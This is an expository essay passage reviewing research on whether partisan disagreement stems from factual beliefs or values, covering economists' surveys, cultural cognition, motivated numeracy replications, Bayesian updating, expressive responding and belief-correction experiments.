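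Disagreements about objects that can't suffer are the hardest to explain as factual. Conservatives rated the flag and the Bible as more vulnerable than liberals did, and Womick and colleagues asked 396 people whether they literally thought these objects were alive. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average answer was 1.4, compared with 1.1 for a frying pan and a block of concrete. Conservatives gave somewhat higher answers, and the researchers conclude that seeing the Bible as vulnerable is more than a metaphor. But in their analysis, belief that the objects are alive accounted for only about a quarter of the link between conservatism and seeing them as vulnerable. The rest may be reverence, since a person who says that a Bible is vulnerable to mistreatment may mean that defacing it is wrong, which is a value judgment.

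The ratings are therefore mixed claims, so not all of the variation they explain can be attributed to factual belief. A better test would be to ask each side for numbers, such as how many of every thousand undocumented immigrants suffer a violent crime in a year, and to ask separately how bad it is when that happens. If two people gave the same number but still rated immigrants' vulnerability differently, they would be disagreeing about something other than the risk of violence.

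### Economists' estimates and economists' values

Milton Friedman claimed in 1953 that differences over economic policy usually come from different predictions about what the policies would do. Economists are good subjects for a test of this claim because they are used to putting numbers on their beliefs. In 1996, Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba tested it by surveying specialists at 40 leading American research universities, and they reported the results in *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies* (1998). Sixty-five labor economists (39 percent of those contacted) and 69 economists who study taxes and public spending (66 percent) replied.

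The respondents marked how strongly they favored or opposed policies in their own field on a scale from 0 to 100. They gave their best estimates of relevant quantities, such as how many teenage jobs a higher minimum wage would destroy. They also answered four questions about values: whether to redistribute more income, whether to do so if it didn't reduce efficiency, how to weigh efficiency against equality, and how much responsibility society and individuals each have for people's welfare. Fuchs and colleagues added the four answers to get one score from right to left.

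They then worked out how much of the variation in support for each policy they could explain with the values score, with the relevant estimates, or with both. The table gives eight of their thirteen results. The first two columns needn't add up to the third, because values and estimates explain some of the same variation.

| Policy | Values alone | Estimates alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Labor economists* | | | |
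| Raise the minimum wage | 51% | 3% | 51% |
| Raise welfare payments to poor families | 47% | 4% | 51% |
| Let unions form when most workers sign cards | 36% | 11% | 41% |
| End affirmative action | 28% | 20% | 36% |
| *Public economists* | | | |
| Raise the gasoline tax | 21% | under 1% | 23% |
| Expand tax-favored retirement accounts | 19% | 18% | 31% |
| Pay for schools from state funds instead of local funds | 11% | 24% | 27% |
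| Require personal retirement savings accounts | 2% | 9% | 10% |

Averaged over all thirteen, values alone explained about 26 percent of the variation, estimates alone about 10 percent, and the two together about 33 percent. The minimum wage is the most striking case. Economists have argued for decades about how many jobs it eliminates, yet a labor economist's estimate of that number barely helped predict whether he or she wanted to raise the minimum wage.

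The respondents did disagree about the facts. For each quantity, they gave a range they were 95 percent sure contained the true value. On the typical question, 41 percent of the labor economists' ranges and 34 percent of the public economists' ranges missed their own field's average estimate. Although their estimates were far apart and they were quite sure of them, their differences over policy were still more closely related to their values than to their estimates.

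Fuchs and colleagues discussed the possibility that the values questions weren't purely about values. For example, someone who thinks redistribution does great damage to the economy may call equality unimportant only because of that damage. The researchers weren't persuaded, but they admitted that it was hard to design a test that would settle the matter.

Two of the survey questions offer a partial test of whether support for redistribution depends on beliefs about efficiency. One asked whether to redistribute more income, and the other asked the same thing but assumed no loss of efficiency. That assumption moved the average answer toward redistribution by about 12 points out of 100 among labor economists and 16 among public economists. Support for redistribution was therefore partly what Sen called a non-basic value judgment, since it changed with an assumption about the facts. The values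 score includes the answers to both questions, so beliefs about efficiency may account for some of what it appears to explain.

### Fairness and efficiency in tax policy

Economists might be unusual, since they have all read much the same research. In *Understanding Tax Policy* (2021), Stantcheva surveyed representative samples of the American public, about 2,000 people per survey, on income taxes and on the estate tax, which the government charges on the wealth that rich people leave when they die. She asked what people knew about the tax system, how they thought taxes affect behavior, who they thought gains and loses, what they considered fair, and whether they trusted the government.

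Stantcheva then split the gap between Republicans' and Democrats' policy views among these factors, using a method whose results don't depend on the order in which the factors enter the calculation. Most of the gap was associated with views about fairness, the benefits of redistribution, and the government. Beliefs about economic damage were associated with a smaller part, although Republicans expected high taxes to discourage work and new businesses more than Democrats did. People who thought inequality was a serious problem tended to want more progressive taxes even if they expected those taxes to hurt the economy.

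She also showed some participants short teaching videos. One explained who wins and who loses from a tax, another explained how taxes can reduce economic activity, and a third covered both subjects and the trade-off between them. The first and third videos increased support for more progressive taxes, while the second had no effect.

Stantcheva traces the partisan gap to different social preferences and views of government, and her surveys support that explanation. But as she recognizes, "social preferences" in her sense include factual beliefs. Whether redistribution helps poor families is a factual question, and whether the government wastes the money is largely factual too. The videos in her experiment taught people how taxes work without telling them what is right, so the one on winners and losers changed people's minds with facts. The experiment suggests that some facts affect people's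 views on taxes much more than others. Stevenson would have expected this, since he thought that people's attitudes determine which beliefs are relevant. Someone who cares mainly about how the poor are doing will want to know who gains from a tax, and may consider its effect on growth irrelevant.

### What the correlations leave open

Surveys like these tend to exaggerate the relative importance of whichever factor the researchers measured better. A measure's *reliability* is the share of the variation in people's answers that reflects real differences between them rather than noise. The share of verdicts that a measure appears to explain is the true share multiplied by its reliability. Suppose that beliefs and values each explain 25 percent of the variation in people's verdicts. A values score with a reliability of 0.9 will appear to explain 0.9 × 25, or about 22 percent. A belief measured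 with one awkward question whose reliability is 0.4 will appear to explain only 10 percent.

Fuchs and colleagues measured respondents' values more reliably than their factual estimates, because they used four questions for values and only one for each estimate. Answers to the values questions correlated at about 0.7 with one another, which gives their total a reliability of about 0.9. Respondents also read the questions in different ways. Even "What share of wealth do the richest 1 percent of households own?" was ambiguous, because some people count pensions as wealth and others don't.

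Noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though. Among labor economists, the typical single values question correlated at 0.53 with a policy view, and the typical estimate correlated at 0.18. If noise in the estimates alone caused that difference, only about an eighth of the variation in them would be real, since (0.18/0.53)² is about 0.12. Fuchs and colleagues checked one cause of noise, differences over what the question meant, for one quantity, how strongly men's working hours respond to their wages. Those differences would account for less than a fifth of the spread in the answers.

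A belief can matter to everyone's verdict without explaining why their verdicts differ. Suppose everyone in a town with speed cameras believes that the cameras save ten lives a year. Because they all share this belief, it can't explain why some residents support the cameras and others don't. Yet every supporter might change sides on learning that the cameras save nobody. The share of variation that a belief explains therefore doesn't measure how many people would change their minds if they stopped holding it.

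The correlations also don't show whether people's factual beliefs or their policy views came first. People who already favor a policy may adopt beliefs that support it, as some experiments on group identity suggest. In that case, even a strong link between the two would exaggerate the influence of factual beliefs. Fuchs and colleagues found weak links between economists' values and their estimates more often than chance would produce, but couldn't tell whether the values had shaped the estimates or the reverse. The values and estimates also left about two-thirds of the variation in policy views unexplained. Some of that variation must be noise, and some must come from beliefs and values the researchers didn't ask about.

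### Issue by issue

Factual beliefs seem to account for much more of the disagreement on some issues than on others, so a single figure for all political disagreement would mean little.

Of the issues that Womick and colleagues studied, the environment is the one where disagreement most plausibly rests on different beliefs about the world. After they controlled for ideology and moral foundations, ratings of the environment's vulnerability explained another 10 percent of the variation in how wrong people thought certain acts were. One of those acts was teaching children that global warming is a myth, and people's judgment of that surely depends on whether they believe it is a myth. Vulnerability is also partly a factual question, since scientists can measure much of what makes a reef or a forest vulnerable.

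The same calculation added 5 percent for acts against immigrants and transgender people, and 2 percent for acts against the authorities, such as showing a police officer no respect. For these acts, the ratings mix risks that researchers could measure with opinions about what counts as mistreatment. Better figures on violence might narrow these disputes but probably wouldn't end them.

The ratings added 4 percent for burning a Bible or a cross, where most of the disagreement is probably about reverence. Conservatives rate a four-week-old fetus as more vulnerable than liberals do, but abortion looks similar in that both sides can accept the same account of how an embryo develops and still disagree about whether it can be wronged.

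Values predict views on welfare payments, the minimum wage and progressive taxes much better than beliefs about economic damage do, among economists and in the general public. Stantcheva's videos suggest that facts about who gains and who loses can still change people's views on taxes. Nobody asked the labor economists which families would be better off under a higher minimum wage, and their answers might have predicted their views better than their estimates of lost jobs did.

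Affirmative action lies in between. Economists who attributed more of the pay gap between men and women to employer discrimination were more opposed to ending affirmative action, even among those with similar values. On retirement accounts, beliefs about how much the accounts add to national saving mattered about as much as values. On school funding, beliefs mattered more than values, and economists who favored state funding tended to think it would raise test scores.

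## How does group identity shape what people take to be fact?

People's factual beliefs may match their political views partly because they adopt beliefs that suit the views they already hold. Psychologists call it *motivated reasoning* when people weigh evidence so as to reach the conclusion they want. They may want it because it fits a moral conviction, or because their friends and allies hold it. If people often reason this way, some factual disagreements grow out of value disagreements, and evidence will settle fewer of them than one might hope.

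### Cultural cognition

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people pay attention to the dangers that support their preferred way of life. Someone who dislikes big business will notice pollution, for example, because pollution is a reason to restrain business. Douglas had sorted ways of life by how strongly a society binds its members to the group and how strictly it ranks them.

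Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues made this idea testable with surveys and experiments. *Cultural cognition* is the hypothesis that people form beliefs about risks and related facts that fit their group's values. The researchers measure those values on two scales. One, from hierarchy to egalitarianism, covers attitudes toward ranked institutions such as armies, churches and large companies. The other, from individualism to communitarianism, covers attitudes toward solidarity. The scales are separate, so a person who favors strict ranks can favor either strong duties to the community or few.

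Individualists value commerce and industry, so the hypothesis predicts that they will doubt that either does much harm to the environment. Egalitarians and communitarians associate industry with inequality and selfishness, so it predicts that they will readily believe industry is harmful.

Values also seem to affect whom people count as an expert. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman showed American adults the photograph and résumé of an invented scientist with superb credentials, and an excerpt from a book attributed to him. Some participants read a warning about dangerous, human-caused warming, and others read that such a conclusion was premature. When the scientist gave the warning, 88 percent of egalitarian communitarians agreed that he was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert, but only 23 percent of hierarchical individualists did.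 Hierarchical individualists were much more likely to accept him when he expressed doubt. The results were similar for scientists who wrote about nuclear waste and concealed handguns.

In a related survey, people with different values also disagreed about what most experts believe. No group's answers were consistently closer than the others' to the reports of the US National Academy of Sciences. Two camps can therefore each sincerely claim to follow the science and think the other ignores it.

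People can disagree in this way even about what they see on a screen. In 2007, the US Supreme Court ruled that any reasonable jury that watched a video of a particular police chase would find that the fleeing driver had put the public in mortal danger. Kahan, Hoffman and Braman showed the video to ordinary Americans. Most agreed with the Court, but people with different cultural values agreed at noticeably different rates.

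Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, attribute such divisions to *identity-protective cognition*, which is motivated reasoning aimed at staying in good standing with one's group. One voter's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, so being wrong does that voter no harm. An opinion that offends friends, neighbors or customers may do the voter serious harm. Each person may therefore gain by believing what the group believes, even though everyone loses if the country fails to deal with a real danger. Kahan and colleagues stress that few facts become signs of group membership. Americans do not divide along group lines over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, for example.

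Critics have questioned how much cultural cognition explains. The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued that cultural values account for only a small fraction of the variation in how people perceive risks. This suggests that most people's fears have other sources, though people at opposite ends of the cultural scales may still differ widely on a few famous issues. Mary Douglas herself complained that Kahan's group had modeled values too closely on American political quarrels and implicitly disparaged people who favor hierarchy.

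### Moral verdicts and beliefs about consequences

A moral conviction can shape factual beliefs even when no group is involved. Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, asked people how wrong an act is in itself, whatever its results, and what results they expected it to have. Some acts came from invented dilemmas, such as killing one person to save several from a runaway trolley, and others from real controversies such as capital punishment. In both cases, the more immoral people thought an act was in itself, the less good they expected it to do. Someone can consistently believe that executions are wrong and that they deter murder, but people who held the first belief tended not to hold the second.

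This correlation could also arise in the opposite direction, because expecting an act to do harm gives people a reason to condemn it. Liu and Ditto therefore gave participants an essay arguing either that capital punishment is inherently moral or that it is inherently immoral. Neither essay contained information about the costs or benefits of capital punishment, but reading one changed participants' beliefs about them. Sen's test for a derived value judgment is whether it changes when the factual assumptions do, whereas here the factual beliefs changed when the moral judgment did. The change may not have lasted, however, because people may answer questions in line with a moral argument they have just read.

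Liu, Wojcik and Ditto argue in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity* that people tend to confuse what is morally good with what works. Thinking that the right policy has terrible results is uncomfortable, and believing that it also works best removes the discomfort. In *What is right is right*, Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto describe three processes by which a whole political camp might come to share such beliefs: an issue takes on moral significance, people construct factual-sounding justifications for their moral verdict, and others reinforce it. For example, people might come to see giving clean needles to drug users as wrong, then persuade themselves that it increases drug use, and then hear everyone they know repeat the claim.

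Many people think it is acceptable for morality to influence belief. *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* reports three studies in which participants treated moral considerations as legitimate reasons to believe something that the evidence did not support. A typical case is believing that a friend accused of a crime is innocent.

Liu and Ditto concluded that in moral reasoning "a clean separation of opinion and fact may be difficult to achieve" (quoted in Pacific Standard's *Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'*). Their evidence concerns how people form beliefs, and it doesn't undermine the distinction between factual and moral claims. "Executions deter murder" is still a factual claim, and a good study could show that one side is wrong. But when people on the two sides are asked for their factual beliefs, some of their answers will probably be moral judgments stated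 as facts.

### The motivated numeracy test

Kahan and colleagues used a small table of figures to test two explanations for why people reason badly about political facts, with 1,111 American adults as subjects. If people find the evidence hard to understand, those who are good with numbers should disagree less. If they are protecting their identities, skill with numbers might only help them do so.

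Some participants read about a trial of a new cream for skin rashes. They saw the counts below, without the percentages, and had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than people who didn't.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 74.8% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 83.6% |

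People who used the cream did worse than those who didn't. Of the 298 users, 223 got better (74.8 percent), compared with 107 of the 128 non-users (83.6 percent). People are tempted to conclude that the cream works because 223 is by far the largest number in the table, but the counts can't be compared directly because many more people used the cream than didn't. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so that the correct answer was that the cream helped.

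The remaining participants saw the same numbers in a story about gun control. The rows now stood for cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns, and the columns gave the number of cities where crime had risen or fallen. The researchers again swapped the headings for some participants. Liberals would presumably prefer to find that the ban reduced crime, and conservatives that it increased crime. All participants also took a nine-question test of *numeracy*, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers.

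Fifty-nine percent of participants got the task wrong. In the cream versions, politics made no difference to people's answers, and 75 percent of the most numerate tenth of participants answered correctly. In the gun control versions, only 57 percent of the most numerate tenth did, and people were more likely to find the correct answer when it suited their politics. Among those who got three answers right on the numeracy test, people whose politics fitted the correct answer were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than people whose politics didn't. Among those who got seven right, the gap was 45 points. Numeracy seemed to make partisans disagree more, but the estimate was rough, because the 20-point difference between the two gaps had a margin of error of 16 points.

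Kahan and colleagues attribute the wider gap to when people stop thinking. A glance at the table suggests the wrong answer. People who welcome that answer accept it, and the numerate among them do no better than anyone else. Those who don't welcome it look again, but only the numerate can work out what the table shows. The predicted benefit of high numeracy fits this account, at 21 points for conservatives and 32 for liberals when the correct answer suited them, but only 3 and 11 when it didn't.

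*Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) objects that this process involves "plenty of motivation to reason, but no motivated reasoning". By Kahan's definition, motivated reasoners adjust the weight they give evidence to suit their group. But people who stop at the first answer haven't adjusted that weight, and people who continue are doing the arithmetic correctly, so their politics affects only how hard they work. The objection seems right, but a public that checks only unwelcome results would still end up with biased beliefs.

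If Kahan and colleagues are right about the numeracy effect, teaching people more mathematics and science will not end political disputes over facts, and might deepen them. They recommend trying to stop facts from becoming symbols of group loyalty.

### Repeating the test

*Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) lists four later replications with similar results. In one, Kahan and Ellen Peters repeated their own study with 1,596 people. Washburn and Skitka tested 1,347 people on issues that included health care, nuclear power and same-sex marriage. Khanna and Sood ran three studies on gun regulation, and Nurse and Grant tested 504 Australians on climate change.

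Connor and colleagues tested 746 people, mostly British. Some read a table about whether a stricter entry policy reduced radicalization among immigrants, and the others read the skin cream table. They report reproducing motivated numeracy, but they found no evidence for the most surprising part of the original result, that highly numerate people were more polarized. Their sample was less than half the 1,600 they had planned, so they may have missed a modest effect.

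Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, did not find the effect. People in their study reasoned in a motivated way, but the more numerate were no more prone to it. Kahan objected that the study did not count as a failed replication, because it had far fewer participants and hardly any conservatives. The statistician Andrew Gelman published the correspondence in *Failure of failure to replicate* and largely sided with Kahan. Sloman conceded both limitations but stood by the report. Kahan was right that a study so small and lopsided could show little about Americans in general.

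Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) designed the study in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* to meet this objection. They tested 2,355 people from a panel chosen at random to represent the American population, and checked beforehand with one of the original researchers that the panel was representative enough. Each participant read a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes that used the same numbers as the original study.

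People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. But numeracy helped about equally whether the answer was welcome (an estimated benefit of 0.111) or unwelcome (0.110). On gun control, the original topic, the pattern leaned in the opposite direction. Politics made a difference of 19 points among people with below-average numeracy and 2 points among the rest, although the contrast between the two groups was not statistically significant.

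This is the best single test of the numeracy effect so far, and other studies have reached similar results. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, showed 1,500 Americans tables about masks, lockdowns, vaccines and the drug hydroxychloroquine a few days before the 2020 election. They expected Democrats and Republicans to read the tables differently, but found no significant difference on any table. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* reports that numerate people made smaller errors overall and were no more inclined than others to err in the direction they favored.

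How many replications have succeeded or failed depends on what one calls a replication. Connor and colleagues listed four successes, while Stagnaro and colleagues counted one independent success, six failures and three mixed results. The claim that numerate people are generally the most biased now looks doubtful. The simpler claim, that people read data a little more accurately when they like what the data show, has held up better, though not for COVID-19.

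Much of the error has nothing to do with politics. In *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, Yu and Opfer (2024) showed 1,000 Americans the same numbers in one of two formats. Some saw the usual table, and others saw two lines of equal length, each shaded to show the share of increases and decreases. Accuracy was 75 percent higher with the lines, whether the topic was skin cream or guns and whether or not people liked the answer. A council that wants residents to agree on what a study found may gain more from a better chart than from asking them to set politics aside.

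### The Bayesian alternative

Yu and Opfer found no motivated numeracy when they sorted people by political identity, but they did find it when they sorted them by what they already believed about gun control and crime. Democrats and Republicans differ in their beliefs as well as their loyalties, so a person might misread a table because the correct answer would embarrass their party, or only because it seems implausible.

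Prior beliefs can affect answers even where no party has a stake. One of Maguire and colleagues' tables compared COVID-19 patients with flu patients. Regardless of what the data showed, 86 percent of participants read the table as showing that a dry cough was more common with COVID-19, presumably because they had heard so on the news. Prior beliefs may also have affected answers in the original study. Even after Kahan and colleagues allowed for politics and numeracy, people were about 26 points more likely to find the correct answer when the data showed that the gun ban increased crime. The researchers suggested that many participants of all political views expected a ban to be ineffective.

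It can be reasonable to judge evidence by what one already believes. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, can be written as:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose Maya and Carl read a study reporting that a gun ban reduced crime. Before reading it, Maya thought it 80 percent likely that the ban works (odds of 4 to 1), and Carl thought it 20 percent likely (1 to 4). Both think there is an even chance that the study is sound, that a sound study gets the right answer, and that an unsound one is right half the time.

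If the ban works, the study will find that it does with a probability of 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. If the ban doesn't work, the study will find that it does only when the study is unsound and the coin lands that way, which has a probability of 0.25. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3. Maya's odds that the ban works rise to 12 to 1, or 92 percent, and Carl's rise to 3 to 4, or 43 percent. Although they have read the same evidence by the same rule, Carl still thinks the ban probably doesn't work.

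By the same rule, they now disagree about the study too, with Maya thinking it 62 percent likely that the study was sound and Carl only 29 percent. In a survey, supporters of the ban would praise the study and opponents of the ban would dismiss it, even though neither Maya nor Carl cares what any group thinks. Participants in the 2011 experiment may have doubted the scientist's expertise for the same reason.

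Differences in trust have similar effects. If *r* is a reader's estimate of the chance that a source is sound, the likelihood ratio in this example is (1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*). The ratio is 3 for a reader who gives the source an even chance of being sound. A reader who thinks the source worthless has a ratio of 1 and is right to ignore the study. Two people who began with the same beliefs but trusted different newspapers could come to disagree more and more without either making an error.

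Suppose Dana reads the same study. She has no opinion on the ban, so her odds are 1 to 1, but she belongs to a gun club and does not want the ban to work. She should multiply her odds by 3, but she persuades herself that the study is so biased that its result counts slightly against the ban, and multiplies them by 3/4 instead. Her odds are now 3 to 4, the same as Carl's. If the study had found that the ban failed, she would have given it full weight.

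Carl's answer comes from his prior belief and Dana's from an identity-driven likelihood ratio, but a researcher who sees only their final answers can't distinguish the two causes. One remedy is to measure people's beliefs before showing them any evidence, then compare people who have the same prior belief but belong to different parties. Bago, Rand and Pennycook did this in *Reasoning about climate change* (2023), and also varied how much their participants could think.

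Americans in two experiments read six arguments about climate change, half supporting the view that humans cause it and half opposing it. Some participants could take as long as they liked. Others had 28 seconds per argument and had to remember a pattern of dots at the same time, which left them little capacity to reflect. Time to think widened the gap between people who already accepted human-caused climate change and people who didn't. If people use reasoning to defend their party, it should also have widened the gap between Democrats and Republicans with the same prior beliefs, but it did not.

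Republicans are the clearest example. Given time to think, those who doubted climate change agreed more with the skeptical arguments, while those who accepted it agreed less. Thinking had no clear effect on responses to the arguments for climate change, perhaps because people had heard most of them before. Bago and colleagues tested this explanation in a further study of 4,733 people and found that thinking strengthened the influence of prior beliefs most when the argument was unfamiliar.

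These results count against the idea that people mainly use careful thought to protect their party, but they don't show that identity is unimportant. Party still had some influence on how people judged the arguments, whether or not they had time to think. Bago and colleagues also acknowledge that people may have been inventing excuses for their existing beliefs, which would look the same as an honest attempt at consistency. Identity may also have produced those beliefs. Kahan, quoted by Maguire and colleagues, argues that a partisan's motivation to agree with the group can cause both the prior belief and the weight given to new evidence. If so, comparing only people with the same prior belief removes part of the effect researchers want to measure.

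When Stagnaro and colleagues also accounted for prior beliefs, the advantage of a politically welcome answer fell only slightly, from 9.3 to 8.1 points. This suggests that identity has some influence of its own. But if prior beliefs were measured imperfectly, a similar advantage could remain even if identity had no influence of its own, because party membership would also roughly indicate what people believed.

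Michael Thaler found a neater solution in *The Fake News Effect* (2024). He asked Americans to estimate politically sensitive quantities by giving a number that they thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below. He then told them that the truth was higher or lower than their number, and that this message came from a source that either always told the truth or always lied. Given a participant's own estimate, both messages were equally likely to be true, so neither should have changed that person's opinion of the source. Yet people were more likely to believe the source when the message favored their party. If their estimates were honest, prior beliefs can't explain that difference, so at least some people do what Dana did.

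### Expressive responding

Some partisans may answer survey questions to show loyalty rather than to report what they believe, which is called *expressive responding*. Just after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, when his administration was disputing reports about the size of the crowd, Schaffner and Luks showed Americans two unlabeled photographs (*Misinformation or Expressive Responding?*, 2018). One was of that crowd and the other was of the much larger crowd at Barack Obama's inauguration in 2009. Asked which photograph had more people in it, about 15 percent of Trump's voters chose the emptier one, compared with 2 percent of Hillary Clinton's voters and 3 percent of nonvoters. So many of Trump's voters are unlikely to have missed the difference, which suggests that some answered out of loyalty.

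In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), Bullock, Gerber and colleagues tried to measure how often people give answers that favor their party without firmly believing them. They paid participants for correct answers to questions that Democrats and Republicans usually answer differently, such as how the economy had fared under a particular president. Small payments shrank the gap between the parties by about 55 percent in one experiment and 60 percent in another. When participants could also earn a smaller sum by admitting they didn't know, the gap shrank by about 80 percent. Many apparently had no firm belief and, without the payment, had given the answer that favored their party.

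Prior, Sood and Khanna reached a similar conclusion about economic conditions in *You Cannot Be Serious* (2015). Supporters of the president's party usually rate the economy more highly than its opponents do. In surveys of representative samples, the researchers offered some participants money for accurate answers and simply asked others to answer accurately. Both treatments significantly reduced the gap. The request worked without payment, which suggests that many people use a question about unemployment to express their feelings about the president unless they are asked to be accurate.

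However, besides making people honest, payment may make them think harder, in which case their unpaid answers were careless but sincere. It can also lead them to give the answer they expect the researcher to mark as correct. A man who thinks the government fakes its unemployment figures may still report the official figure to earn a dollar. The parties' answers would then converge even though their beliefs had not.

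Later studies have found less insincerity. In *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information-Seeking Behavior* (2021), Peterson and Iyengar paid some participants for correct answers and let everyone look up information first. Payment narrowed the partisan gap only modestly and did not change which sources people consulted. Their choices resembled what they read online outside the survey. Peterson and Iyengar conclude that most partisans sincerely believe what they say, partly because they get their information from congenial sources.

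People who endorse rumors seem especially likely to believe what they say. In *Telling the Truth about Believing the Lies?* (2018), Berinsky tried several ways to discourage insincere answers and found little evidence that Republicans who called Obama a Muslim were only expressing dislike. Graham and Yair likewise concluded that most Republicans who said fraud had decided the 2020 election meant it. The photographs, economic statistics and rumors differ in how easily people can see that the loyal answer is false. Anyone can compare two crowds, but few people can check an election count, so someone who trusts the source of a rumor has little reason to doubt it.

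Khanna and Sood reexamined the motivated numeracy test in *Motivated Responding in Studies of Factual Learning* (2018). They showed people tables about gun regulation and paid some of them for reading the tables correctly. Payment reduced the bias, so some unpaid participants had evidently understood an unwelcome result and chosen not to report it. But people paid to report unwelcome results accurately were also more biased in judging whether the studies were credible. If a mediator gets both sides to agree on what a study found, the two sides may therefore start arguing about whether the study was any good.

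## Does agreement on the facts end the dispute?

If a verdict rests on a false belief, correcting the belief should change the verdict. In a *swap test*, one side of a dispute takes on the other side's factual beliefs, keeps its own values, and sees whether its verdict changes. Some experiments are a rough version of this test. Researchers correct one or a few of people's beliefs, but never all of them, and then ask for their opinion again. In most of these experiments, people accept the correction but their opinion barely changes. A difference in values is one of several possible explanations.

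The easiest version of the test is to ask people to imagine being wrong about the facts. Ellsworth and Ross (1983), in *Public Opinion and Capital Punishment*, surveyed 500 people in Northern California, of whom 58.8 percent favored the death penalty, 30.8 percent opposed it and the rest were undecided. Respondents generally knew little about the relevant facts, and said their attitude would stay the same if their beliefs about deterrence turned out to be wrong. They also tended to endorse every reason that fitted their side. Ellsworth and Ross suggested that the attitude might come from an emotional sense of one's own ideology rather than from reasons.

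These answers are predictions, and people may predict their own reactions badly. Admitting that a fact would change your mind can feel like losing the argument in advance, and someone who has always believed in deterrence may not know what they would think if they stopped believing in it.

### False claims by a favored candidate

In *Processing political misinformation* (2017), Swire, Berinsky and colleagues changed people's beliefs instead of asking them to imagine a change. In November 2015, they showed 1,776 Americans eight statements that Donald Trump had made while campaigning. Four were false, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism, and four were true. Participants rated their belief in each from 0 to 10, then read a short explanation of why it was true or false, with a reputable source. Either immediately or a week later, they rated the statements again and said how likely they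 were to vote for Trump.

Democrats and Republicans both changed their beliefs substantially, including the 323 Republicans who supported Trump, although the change had partly faded after a week. Trump's supporters became only slightly less likely to vote for him. Republicans who had not supported him became slightly more likely to vote for him, by 0.22 points on the rating scale immediately and 0.35 after a week. These changes in voting intentions were about the same when the statements were not attributed to Trump, so they probably reflect ordinary drift during a campaign. Supporters who gave up more of their false beliefs did not turn away from him more than other supporters did.

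The study shows that people can reject a politician's claims without rejecting the politician. But it gave them a weak reason to reject him, because they learned that four of his statements were false and four were true. A voter who already assumed that candidates are wrong half the time had no reason to think less of him.

### How many immigrants, and what they are like

Americans overestimate how many immigrants live in their country. In one survey, their average guess was 28 percent of the population when the true figure was 12. *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019) reports seven experiments over 11 years that gave some respondents the correct figure. One of the researchers writes in Good Authority, a political science publication, that in one experiment estimates dropped by 6 points among people who saw the figure and by 11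 points among people whose own guess was explicitly corrected.

Seeing the correct figure did not move views on immigration in a consistent direction. Hopkins and colleagues' 2016 draft gives results from four of the surveys, on a scale from 1 (increase immigration a lot) to 5 (decrease it a lot). In 2006, people who guessed and then saw the correct figure averaged 3.74, compared with 3.51 for those who only guessed, so the correction seemed to make them more restrictive. In 2008 the difference was reversed, with people who read the figure averaging 3.53 and those who only guessed averaging 3.83. Two surveys in 2010, with 957 and 906 people, showed a combined shift of 0.10 toward restriction, with a standard error of 0.07.

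The 2010 result is unlikely to come from a sample too small to show a real effect. Its margin of error allows for a shift toward more immigration of at most about 0.04 points, while strong Democrats and strong Republicans differed by 0.58 points in one of those surveys. Correction also made no clear difference among people whose guesses were furthest from the truth. Hopkins and colleagues suspect that many people oppose immigration for other reasons and then guess a number that suits their opposition.

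Grigorieff, Roth and Ubfal (2020), in *Does Information Change Attitudes Toward Immigrants?*, thought people might care more about what immigrants are like than about how many there are. They asked Americans to estimate what share of the population were immigrants, what share were undocumented immigrants, and what share of immigrants were unemployed, in prison or unable to speak English. On average, participants guessed that about 24 percent of immigrants were unemployed. Half the participants then learned the correct answers, including the actual unemployment rate of about 6 percent.

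In the first experiment, with 1,193 people, this information changed beliefs a great deal. It moved the average answer by 69 percent of the gap between Democrats and Republicans on whether immigrants commit more crimes than citizens do, and by 57 percent of the gap on whether immigrants learn English within a reasonable time. Support for admitting more legal immigrants rose by 27 percent of the gap, or 0.13 standard deviations. But an index of five policy questions, some about deportation and legalization, rose by only 9 percent of the gap, a rise that could have been due to chance.

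The second experiment, with 802 people, had similar results at first. Four weeks later, the policy index showed a small but statistically significant effect of 0.12 standard deviations, up from 0.06, although the effect on beliefs had shrunk from 0.37 to 0.21. Perhaps people need time to work out what a new fact implies, but a difference of 0.06 could easily be noise. The facts also led participants in the second experiment to give 36 percent more to a charity that supports immigrants. The facts did not increase the number who signed a petition for more green cards in either experiment.

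Policy views therefore did change, mostly among Republicans and others who started with negative views of immigrants. The clearest change was on legal immigration. Grigorieff and colleagues had predicted this, because learning that most immigrants have jobs and speak English gives people little reason to change their minds about those in the country illegally. *Immigration Is Difficult* (2025), another experiment, tested information about immigration policy itself, which, according to the paper's full title, fosters pro-immigration views. So when a correction fails to change a verdict, the reason may be that few people cared about the fact it corrected.

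### Whether corrections backfire

Some researchers have feared that correcting people makes them believe the false claim more strongly. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported such *backfire effects* in an influential 2010 article, and other studies reported them for vaccines and climate change. Grigorieff and colleagues cite more recent research suggesting that these effects are uncommon. Swire and colleagues found none, even among Trump supporters who were shown corrections of his claims. A week later, belief in the false claims was still lower than before the corrections.

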